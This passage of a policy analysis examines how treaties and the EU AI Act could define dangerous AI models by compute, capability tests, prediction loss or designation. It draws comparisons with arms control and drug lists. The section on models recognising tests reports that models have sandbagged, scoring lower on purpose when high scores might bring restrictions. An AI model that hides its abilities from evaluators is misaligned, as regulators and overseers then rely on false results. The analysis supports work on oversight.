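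Names can also stay on a list for too long. Once unrestricted models can do everything a listed model can, listing it burdens its developer without protecting anyone, so a treaty body would need to remove names as regularly as it added them. It could come close to the speed of Lutnick's letter if states let a small office add and remove names without a vote. The office would have much the same power that members of Congress questioned in June, so states would probably want it to apply a published test.

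## Defining classes of AI models by compute, capability or effect

A published test for dangerous AI models would define a class of controlled items, and drafters could write it in any of the three forms already used for chemicals, drugs and chips.

| Kind of definition | Earlier example | Version for AI | When officials can apply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | The formula for the sarin family | Models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, or by an unapproved method | Before training starts |
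| Functional | The limit on a chip's processing performance | Models that reach a set score in a hacking test | During training or afterwards |
| Effect-based | Britain's rule on psychoactive substances | Models that could cause a catastrophe | Often only after the harm |

The comparison with chemistry is weakest for training compute, which describes how the developer made the model. A chemical formula describes the molecule itself. An inspector with a copy of the weights can count the parameters, but the file does not record how much text the developer trained them on. To learn that, the inspector needs the developer's records or has to watch the chips during training.

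Compute is also an unstable proxy for danger, because a training run of a given size produces a more capable model as methods improve. Sarin, by contrast, will be as poisonous in twenty years as it is now.

### Counting the operations

A developer can estimate training compute in advance:

operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

A token is a piece of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more, which makes six. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the total is

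6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

This is above a limit of 10²⁴ but below one of 10²⁵. To meet the lower limit, the developer could either cut the training text to about 2.4 trillion tokens or shrink the model to about 11 billion parameters.

The formula works less well for reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practises tasks and the training process rewards its better attempts. The model writes many answers, and a second model often grades them. The European Union's guidelines therefore include a count based on hardware, which multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reach. For example, 1,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, running for 30 days at 40% of their peak, perform about 10²⁴ operations. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, uses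 this method and counts the 32 chips that did the grading in each reinforcement learning stage. A treaty would have to specify whether grading counts.

### The draft by Scher and colleagues

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty based on compute limits. The United States and China would lead the agreement. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants governments to halt progress towards AI far more intelligent than people.

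| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No report or approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Advance report with all code and data, approval by American and Chinese inspectors on site, approved techniques only |
| More than 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| More than 10²³, if it is further training of an existing model | Prohibited |

The draft uses the higher of two totals, the raw number of operations and the number after conversion to a standard 16-bit format, so developers could not lower their count by using numbers with fewer bits.

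The main limit is slightly below the compute used to train models that were near the state of the art in August 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues do not expect models under the limit to be dangerous with the methods of that time, and they wanted a margin in case methods improved. They chose the 10²² limit so that hobbyists would not cross it by accident. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take a week to reach it and two years to reach 10²⁴.

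The separate post-training limit deals with models that already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations and had published the weights of many of them. A treaty could not stop people from running those models, but it could stop anyone from greatly improving them. The limit of 10²³ operations is about 1.6% of the operations used to train the 70-billion-parameter model above. The draft limits each run and has no explicit rule for adding runs together, so a developer might try ten runs of 9 × 10²² in a row, though each would still need the inspectors' approval.

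Other treaty proposals set very different compute thresholds. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) lists thresholds of 10²¹ (Miotti and Wasil), 10²³ (Bilge), 10²⁴ (Trager and colleagues) and 10²⁵ (the campaign group PauseAI). The 70-billion-parameter model is above the first three and below the fourth. The thresholds differ partly because some proposals require only oversight above them, and partly because, as Scher and colleagues admit, nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model. They call their own numbers guesses.

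### How fast the line drifts

Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 each year. Other estimates vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study that put the yearly improvement at a factor of 2 to 6. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for newer models that matched older ones with less compute. It found yearly reductions by factors of 2 to 400, with a median of about 10, but calls this method quite unreliable. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, gives a range of 3 to 60.

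The table applies four of these rates to the 70-billion-parameter model. The last column shows how low a limit of 10²⁴ would have to go after two years to stop models of the same ability.

| Yearly improvement | Time until an equally capable model needs less than 10²⁴ | Equivalent limit after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 32 months | 2.5 × 10²³ |
| 3 times | 20 months | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| 10 times | 10 months | 10²² |
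| 60 times | 5 months | 2.8 × 10²⁰ |

At ten times a year, the ban would have to cover, within two years, training runs so small that the draft now leaves them unmonitored. At 60 times, sixteen H100s could do the prohibited training in about five hours. Barnett points out that limits on compute would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model.

Progress is uneven, so states could not solve this by dividing the limit by three every year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that efficiency gains depend on the size of the training run. An earlier study estimated a 22,000-fold gain over ten years, but for very small runs of about 10¹⁶ operations the gain may have been only 20-fold. Most of the measured progress also came from a few changes. The switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, accounted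 for 72% of it on a logarithmic scale. A limit might therefore work for several years and then become outdated within months.

### Ability that the count misses

Developers can also make a model more capable in ways that barely count toward a limit on training compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four techniques that Pistillo and Villalobos identified: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, enlarging an already trained model, and using more compute when the model runs. None of the existing compute thresholds that *Beyond Training* examined imposes any duty on compute used when a model runs.

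When a model undergoes heavy post-training, a compute limit has to specify which operations count. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) examined how best to divide a fixed compute budget between initial training and reinforcement learning. The best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to about 28% for one with 680 million. These are tiny models, and the share may not keep rising. If it were 28% for the 70-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning would add about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, bringing the total to nearly 9 × 10²⁴, still under a limit of 10²⁵. A rule that counted only initial training would then miss more than a quarter of the computation, and perhaps the part that makes the model dangerous.

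Distillation takes even less compute. Training an existing model with 8 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens of answers from a much stronger model takes 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10¹⁰ = 4.8 × 10²⁰ operations, about a twentieth of the amount that would require a report under the Scher draft. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) recommends distillation for this reason, as a way to transfer reasoning that large models acquired through reinforcement learning to small, cheap ones. The student model seldom becomes better than its teacher overall, so a limit on new large models still restricts which abilities distillation can spread, though it cannot remove those that existing models already have.

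### A list of permitted techniques

To slow the drift, the Scher draft controls methods as well as compute. It bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Any training run above 10²² operations may use only techniques on a list that the treaty's technical body maintains. "Techniques" covers almost everything that affects the finished weights, including the model's architecture, data preparation and the training procedure, but not prompting, which leaves the weights unchanged.

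The draft lists permitted training techniques, so a slow approval procedure holds developers back. Using a new technique in larger runs is illegal until officials approve it. Under the drug conventions, by contrast, delay helps the maker, because a new substance is legal until the Commission lists it. Making a small change to a known technique does not avoid the draft's restriction, because the variant is not on the list either.

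This approach would cover too much, since most new techniques are harmless and some would make models safer or less wasteful. Officials would also have to decide when a change amounts to a new technique, because an inspector cannot treat every small change as one, such as reordering the training data or adjusting a setting. The draft lets officials approve a set of small changes before a run begins, which deals with the ones the developer expected.

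Defining the whole field of AI by method has a different weakness, because researchers could move to methods outside the definition. Scher and colleagues feared this would happen if the treaty covered only machine learning, the family of methods in use today. So they defined AI very broadly, as a computational system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning, learning or action. They concede that this may be too broad, since it could be read to include a spellchecker.

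### Superintelligence defined by effect

The draft's central ban, which does not mention compute, prohibits states from developing artificial superintelligence. The draft defines this as an AI so far beyond people in cognitive performance that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity".

Nobody can safely test whether a model is superintelligent. A developer might sincerely believe that its model falls well short, while a rival government believes the opposite, and neither could prove its case. The draft treaty therefore requires states to presume that anyone who trains a model in breach of the compute limits and without authorisation is aiming for superintelligence. States would decide individual cases by the compute limits, while the effect-based definition explains the treaty's purpose.

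The presumption makes the rule much more certain, since a developer can calculate the number of operations before training starts. But a hospital group that trained an oversized scan-reading model without permission would also count as trying to build superintelligence, and the draft has no provision for proving otherwise. The group could apply for an exemption beforehand, because the technical body can exempt medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety tests.

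### Placing a model in a capability category

Scher and colleagues would rather limit models by what they can do. A category defined by capability would track danger more closely as methods changed, and it would not restrict large but harmless models.

Suppose a treaty controlled any model that can break into ordinary business software without human help. Evaluators would have to turn this into tasks, such as breaking into 50 programs with flaws the model has not seen. They would give the model the tools an attacker would have, let it try each program and count the successes. The treaty entry might set the threshold at 25 successes.

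Chance would put some models on the wrong side of the line. A model that succeeds 45% of the time on such tasks should fall below it, but would score 25 or more in over a quarter of tests. With 500 tasks and a line of 250, the same model would reach the line in fewer than 2% of tests. Writing 500 realistic, unpublished tasks for every category is a lot of work, and evaluators would have to replace them whenever they leaked.

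Whether a model belongs to a class defined by capability can depend on how it is tested. Scholefield and colleagues report that changes in prompts can significantly alter a model's results. Scher and colleagues expect that someone may discover a prompting method that makes an old model much better at a critical task. A model could then enter a controlled category years after its release, without any change to its weights. The treaty would need either to set a standard test method, which makes results comparable, or to require the strongest known method, which is closer to what an attacker would do but keeps changing.

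Scholefield and colleagues describe Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes may not be dangerous. For example, a model that answers exam questions about viruses may not be able to help a beginner make one. Righetti suggests evidence that would convince a sceptical minister, such as a randomised trial of whether people without training do better with the model's help. Such a trial takes time, however, and a new model may be out before it ends.

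### Models that recognise a test

Righetti's reasoning about failed tests assumes that the model performed as well as it could. Testers have found statements in models' written reasoning that a task looks like an evaluation. In some experiments, models also sandbagged, meaning they scored lower on purpose, when they had information suggesting that a high score would lead to restrictions.

The problem will probably get worse. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who expects models to become more aware of evaluation and training, and the main current ways of auditing their behaviour to become less reliable.

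To detect a hidden ability, evaluators can make tests look more like ordinary work or briefly train the model on the task. Neither method is certain to work, and a developer that wants to avoid control has no reason to help. It could even train the model to do badly on anything that resembles the official test. The older treaties offer little guidance here, because being in a laboratory does not change how a chemical sample behaves.

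A low score is therefore weak grounds for leaving a model out of a category. A high score is much better evidence that the model has the ability, provided the answers were not in its training data. Miotti and Wasil, whose proposals Scholefield and colleagues review, would go further and require developers to supply positive evidence of safety.

### Judging a model before it exists

The main reason Scher and colleagues give for using compute is that anyone with the plans for a new model can estimate the number of operations before training, when nobody can confidently predict what the model will be able to do.

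Barnett explains why testing a catastrophically dangerous model after training would be too late, although testing afterwards is soon enough for many products. A chemist, for example, can make a gram of a new compound, measure how toxic it is and destroy it. Training a model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a cluster of only a few can run it, and the weights of the largest public models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Once rivals know that a dangerous model exists, its developer may have no way to prove that every copy is gone.

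For training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the Scher draft lets officials request copies of the unfinished model for testing and order a pause if they find worrying abilities. Relying on such tests for larger runs would be risky, because an ability might appear between two tests.

Capability tests can also help set the compute limit without deciding individual cases. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) reject tests of dangerous abilities as the main trigger because such tests miss dangers nobody has thought of. They would instead use broad tests to track efficiency. If developers once needed 10²⁵ operations to reach a certain score and now need 2 × 10²⁴, the limit should fall to a fifth of its old value. Scher and colleagues propose a similar plan, and their draft lets the head of the technical body change the limits immediately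 in an emergency, for up to 30 days. Sandbagging would be a problem here too, because models that scored below their true ability would make the limit look adequate for too long.

### Prediction loss as a common limit

In November 2026, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed a measure that falls between compute and capability. In the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts:

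loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" when models reach a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's test text. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. Developers would agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and would cross each one only after reaching a stated goal in understanding and monitoring their models.

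Loss reflects better methods as well as bigger runs, so a definition based on loss should drift less than one based on compute. Loss can also show sudden changes. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. A treaty body that had scheduled its reviews around the earlier trend would have held them far too late.

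In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan replied for Anthropic that loss does not account for reinforcement learning. The figures below include scores on an index of overall capability. They come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply.

| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
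| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models, so a limit on loss would stop it first, yet o1 and o3, which OpenAI trained heavily with reinforcement learning, are both more capable. The same pattern appears on a smaller scale in Anthropic's own models, where three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan also warned that developers could shift the measured loss by changing how they train or test, and that a limit would displace effort from another training stage to reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

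Different companies' figures are not comparable either. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 80. If one splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 125, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.64, and the second figure is past Pachocki's range. Measuring loss per character on a shared text would fix this, but it would still miss the effects of reinforcement learning.

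### Regulating developers or uses instead

Compute limits appeal most to people who want to prevent dangerous models from existing, such as Scher, Barnett, Al Ramiah and their colleagues. They value a number that officials can check through the supply of chips. Critics such as Sara Hooker, whom Scholefield and colleagues cite, object that the link between compute and ability is an observed pattern, not a law of nature. Many defenders of thresholds accept part of this objection. Heim and Koessler call training compute an "initial filter" that identifies models for closer examination. A fixed number seems unable to do more than that for long unless states also restrict research.

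Anthropic favours combining measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The combination would be harder to game than any single figure but would give states more to argue about. Anthropic and OpenAI would both be subject to the limits they are helping to design.

Another approach is to regulate what developers do. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would limit the computing power that AI companies spend on making AI more capable. The limit would cover experiments as well as big training runs, so a company could not avoid it by splitting one run into ten. They note that counting all of a company's work would be simplest, but they exclude some safety research and the computing that serves outside customers. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless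 work than miss work that speeds up progress. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also focuses on the company rather than the model, with figures on how much research AI performs, how well people oversee it and where the computing power goes.

A rule about developers can take effect before there is a model to test. But it depends on access to a company's internal records, and it must also define who counts as a developer. A company could move work to a subsidiary or a contractor, and a small group that distils or modifies a public model might never be large enough to qualify.

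Regulating how models are used would restrict the fewest people. Like the general purpose criterion for chemicals, such a rule would let people have the same model and punish only those who use it for a forbidden purpose. It works best while the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and can watch for misuse. Barnett describes two ways governments could control use more widely. They could look for forbidden work on AI chips, or let the chips run only approved models. For a catastrophically dangerous model, either would mean monitoring even small clusters, which is far more intrusive than watching the few sites that can train one. If the developer has published the weights, people can run the model on hardware unknown to the authorities, who may discover a forbidden use only when it causes damage.

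## Combining general criteria with named items

Names go out of date and general criteria are hard to apply, so many legal texts combine the two. There are three main ways to do this, and they differ in how they treat an item that nobody has named. The residents who wanted to stop loud music could have used any of them:

- A general rule with named examples: no speaker that can reach 90 decibels at one metre, including makes X and Y. An unnamed speaker breaks the rule if it is loud enough.
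- A named list with a catch-all: no speaker of make X or Y, or any similar speaker. An unnamed speaker breaks the rule if it is enough like X or Y.
- A criterion that triggers designation, an official decision that a particular item meets it: the residents' committee may ban any speaker that it finds can reach 90 decibels. An unnamed speaker is legal until the committee names it.

In the chemical weapons entry that gives sarin as an example, the named item illustrates the class. The Stockholm Convention's indicative lists work in much the same way. Arms control treaties gave named items a larger role than illustration.

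### Missiles named and missiles defined

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It also named the existing types, including the American Pershing II and the Soviet SS-20.

Naming specific missiles settled arguments about those near the edge of the definition. Soviet officials put the range of their SS-23 at 400 kilometres, which would have left it outside the ban. Once the treaty named the SS-23, its range no longer mattered, and the Soviet Union had to destroy it. Each side also declared how many missiles of each type it had and where they were, so inspectors could check those numbers and locations. By mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

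The treaty relied on range to cover future missiles. It defined a new ballistic missile's range as the greatest distance it had flown in tests, and a new cruise missile's as the distance it could fly before running out of fuel. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, later identified as the 9M729. Russia replied that the missile could fly no more than 480 kilometres, which was below the 500-kilometre limit. The United States did not publish the intelligence behind its accusation, and outsiders could not measure the range themselves. The dispute was still unresolved when the United States left the treaty in August 2019.

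The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) also had to deal with modified versions of named missiles. It listed the existing long-range types and fixed the number of warheads each would count as carrying, which was ten for the largest Soviet missile, the SS-18. It then defined a "new type" by measurable differences from the old ones. A missile qualified if it had a different number of stages, a different kind of propellant, a 10% change in launch weight or length, or a 5% change in first-stage diameter. It also qualified if it combined a smaller change in length with a large change in the weight it could carry. Lengthening the first stage by 4% and changing nothing else did not create a new type. The exact percentages were somewhat arbitrary, but both sides knew them in advance.

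### Named drugs in sport, and anything similar

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) publishes a list of prohibited substances under the World Anti-Doping Code and updates it at least once a year. Several sections name substances and then add a catch-all for any others with a similar chemical structure or similar biological effects.

Jamaican officials had to apply the catch-all in 2009, when several sprinters, including Yohan Blake, tested positive for methylhexaneamine, a stimulant sold in food supplements. A disciplinary panel cleared the athletes because WADA's list did not name the drug. Jamaica's anti-doping commission appealed, arguing that the drug's structure resembled that of tuaminoheptane, which was on the list. The appeal tribunal agreed and banned four of the sprinters for three months. WADA then added methylhexaneamine to its list by name from January 2010.

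The two panels therefore reached opposite results on the same molecule under the same list. The clause is even looser than the American Analogue Act, since similarity of effect alone can be enough. Sport can tolerate more uncertainty because the penalty is a suspension rather than prison. The current list also treats any stimulant it does not name as a "specified substance", which makes it easier for a panel to shorten the ban. An AI treaty could likewise set lighter penalties for models that fall under a general clause than for models on the list.

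Borrowing the clause itself would be harder. A treaty that restricted two named models "and any similar model" would have the same weakness as the Analogue Act, because "similar" could refer to size, training data or test scores.

### How the European Union designates AI models

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 uses the third method. Its strictest duties for developers apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning models that can perform a wide range of tasks and could cause large-scale harm. Developers must test these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft.

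A model enters the category by having "high-impact capabilities". Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025) point out in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* that the Act defines these by comparison with the most advanced general-purpose models, and they doubt that only the leading models can cause widespread disruption. The comparison also moves as the technology improves, so a model that once matched the best may stop matching them without becoming any safer.

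Measuring capabilities is slow, so Article 51 of the EU AI Act adds a presumption that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has high-impact capabilities, unless the developer shows otherwise. The European Commission says in its answers to common questions that developers should estimate the number of operations before a large training run begins.

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that the model will cross it. According to the Act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52 Procedure*, early notice is especially important for models whose developers plan to publish the weights, because safety measures are harder to apply afterwards.

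With the notification, the developer can argue that its model is an exception, for example by showing that it performs well below the leading ones. Pointing to safeguards generally does not help, because the European Commission regards them as reducing a risk that the model still presents. The duties apply as soon as the model meets the condition and end only if the Commission accepts the developer's case.

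The Commission can also designate a model that is under the threshold, or one that a developer failed to report, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII gives seven criteria for these decisions, listed in Prighter's *Annex XIII*: the number of parameters, the training data, the training compute, the kinds of input and output, test results, the number of users and the model's reach among businesses. The Act presumes that this reach is high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access.

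A developer whose model the Commission has designated under these criteria can ask for reassessment after six months, but must give new, detailed reasons. If the Commission refuses to lift the designation, the developer must wait another six months before asking again. Under Article 52(6), the Commission must publish a list of all models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets.

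A list that names items needs a rule for what each name covers. The European Commission treats all versions that one developer makes from the same large initial training run as one model, whatever the developer calls them. The American directive of June 2026 named Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 separately, but under the Commission's rule they would be one model, because Anthropic says they share the same underlying model.

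A company that modifies another company's model normally becomes responsible for a new one only when the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model that took 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, the threshold would be 2.1 × 10²⁴. This resembles the percentages in START, but a missile's length can be measured directly, while compute can only be checked against records. Compute is also a weak guide to what has changed, since fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards with far less than a third of the original compute. The Commission admits that few modifications reach the threshold today.

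### No public list so far

The Commission's own pages give no sign that it has published the list or designated any model. Its page on Article 52, which shows the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, sets out the duty to publish but does not link to a list. Its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* explains how to submit notifications and requests for reassessment through a confidential system, but names no models. The Commission's page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* reports that the AI Office, the department that supervises these models, has received information from developers and discussed it with them since 2025, but mentions no list or designation.

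The AI Office must nevertheless have some idea of which models belong on the list. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk. The lack of designations may mean that the threshold already covers the models that worry officials most. But without a public list, customers and researchers cannot check which models those are, or whether the Commission has accepted any developer's argument for an exception.

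### ESM3, a model outside the category

The clearest test of the designation power so far is ESM3, a model that the power may not cover. ESM3 was made by the company EvolutionaryScale and designs proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. This could help scientists develop vaccines, but it might also help someone design a biological weapon.

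*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) starts its argument for designation from seven steps between intending a biological attack and carrying it out. Qureshi and colleagues judged that ESM3 could make four of them easier: designing the agent, learning from tests, building it and turning it into a weapon. They acknowledge that these judgements are subjective and that other researchers doubt whether current biological tools add much to the real danger, but they think the developer should at least have to assess the risk.

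The Commission can apply the Annex XIII criteria to ESM3 only if it is a general-purpose model, and the Act does not say whether a wide range of tasks within biology is general enough. One passage in the preamble supports including ESM3, because it treats models with at least a billion parameters and a certain kind of large-scale training as general. The Commission's guidelines weigh against including it. Their criteria are more than 10²³ operations of training compute and the ability to generate language, or to generate images or video from text, and they list models of physical systems as an example of what is excluded.

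There is also a problem with the numbers. Qureshi and colleagues give 1.07 × 10²⁴ operations as the training compute of the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters. With the 771 billion tokens they report, the usual formula gives

6 × (1.4 × 10⁹) × (771 × 10⁹) ≈ 6.5 × 10²¹ operations

Their figure almost certainly belongs to the largest version, with 98 billion parameters, which would have needed only two or three passes through the data to reach it. The small model would have needed about 165.

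| Test | Open version, 1.4 billion parameters | Largest version, 98 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| At least a billion parameters (preamble) | Yes | Yes |
| More than 10²³ operations (guidelines) | Probably not | Yes |
| Generates human language (guidelines) | No | No |
| More than 10²⁵ operations (presumption) | No | No |
| Handles biological sequences, which Annex XIII mentions | Yes | Yes |
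| Anyone can download the weights | Yes | No |

The correction matters because the case for designation depends mainly on the open version, which anyone can run without EvolutionaryScale's safety filters. That version probably fails both parts of the guidelines' test, not just the part about language.

Qureshi and colleagues propose four remedies. The Commission could read "general-purpose" broadly and designate ESM3 now, or rewrite its guidelines to include models that are general within one field. Legislators could amend the Act so that a model need not be general-purpose to be designated. The EU could add biological models to its export controls. Qureshi and colleagues consider immediate designation the easiest option, but would prefer to combine it with new guidelines.

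Immediate designation would be quick but open to challenge, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Act. Amending the Act would be slower but legally much safer. None of the four options would recover copies of the open version already downloaded. Annex XIII mentions biological sequences, but that is of little use if models that work only with biological sequences cannot enter the procedure. A treaty should therefore define its outer category broadly if officials are supposed to use designation for unexpected cases.

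### Who has to prove what

The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations determines who has to produce the evidence about a model, rather than really defining the category. If training a model took 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, the developer must show that it is an exception, whereas the Commission must show that an equally capable model trained with 0.9 × 10²⁵ belongs in the category.

Putting the burden on the developer makes sense because the developer has the weights, the training records and the test results. In the INF dispute the burden fell on the United States, which had to prove the range of a missile that only Russia could examine. The Commission is in a better position because, since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information and access to models, fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, and have a model withdrawn from the market. It may need these powers. *EU AI Office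 would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that an official complained in March 2026 that larger developers had been hesitant to share information.

Designation also gives companies less reason to stay just under a limit, as Nvidia did with the H20. Under the AI Act, a model trained with slightly less than 10²⁵ operations avoids the presumption of systemic risk, but the Commission can still designate it without a new rule. How much this deters developers depends on whether they expect the Commission to use this power.

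Designation gives developers clear notice. A company with an unnamed model below the threshold does not have to guess whether the model meets seven loosely worded criteria, because the extra duties begin only when the Commission decides that it does. The drawback is that the developer of a dangerous model below the threshold also has no extra duties until then.

### When people read the list as complete

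Publishing names helps people apply a rule but also encourages them to check only the names. The first Jamaican panel did this even though the document it was applying contained the catch-all. People with less time and no legal training are even more likely to do so.

An EU list would carry the same risk. A hospital choosing an AI model might assume that officials had examined any unlisted model and found it safe. But the model could be awaiting assessment, its developer could have failed to report it, or nobody might have looked at it. The Commission might also leave out a model, or details that would identify it, to protect trade secrets, and readers would not be able to tell.

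The Commission could reduce the risk by dating the list and publishing two more, one of models under assessment and one of models it has examined and found to be outside the category. The second would be particularly useful because it would distinguish models the Commission had decided to exclude from those it had not ruled on. Developers might object to having their models listed as under assessment before the Commission had decided anything, and some would probably invoke trade secrets.

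The legal effect of leaving a model off the list also depends on whether the rule covers it through a general threshold or an individual designation. In the EU, the developer of a model above the threshold has the extra duties whether or not the model is on the public list. The developer of a model below the threshold has them only if the model is designated. A single list that includes both kinds should therefore mark which models are listed because of their training compute and which because of an individual decision.

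### Whether designation can keep pace

The advantage of a presumption over case-by-case decisions is that it applies without delay. Suppose developers release twelve models a year that belong in the category, and designating each one takes a year. With designation alone, twelve models are waiting at any time. If the presumption immediately covers nine of the twelve, only three are waiting. But if better training methods let developers build most of these models with less compute, the presumption might cover only three, leaving nine waiting.

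The Commission can avoid some of this by changing the threshold, which does not require new legislation. It must do so when changes in technology make the threshold outdated, but whether to raise or lower it is not obvious. More efficient training is a reason to lower it. But as the leading models improve, some models above 10²⁵ operations will fall far behind them, which is a reason to raise it. A single threshold cannot account for both changes, so decisions about individual models become more important as the threshold becomes outdated.

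They also require staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when the enforcement powers began. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* gives a similar figure for everyone in the office who works on AI safety. The European Commission (2025) describes six expert reports it had commissioned on when to treat a model as general-purpose and when it might pose systemic risks. Yet further rules on the designation criteria were among the tasks that an internal document put off for 2026, according to *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

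Another EU law suggests that even a numerical threshold that is easy to check may not produce a quick decision. The Digital Services Act places extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that ChatGPT had 120 million. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the Commission was still considering designation and hoped to decide by the end of March. The decision was delayed because officials were unsure whether a chatbot was the kind of service the law covered, much as the doubt about ESM3 concerns whether it is general-purpose.

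A treaty body could move faster if it could designate a model provisionally, as the 1961 convention already allows for drugs. The developer would take on the duties at once, and the designation would lapse after, say, 90 days unless the body confirmed it with published reasons. Provisional designation would shift the burden of delay from the public to the developer, so it would be easier to justify for testing and security duties than for a ban.
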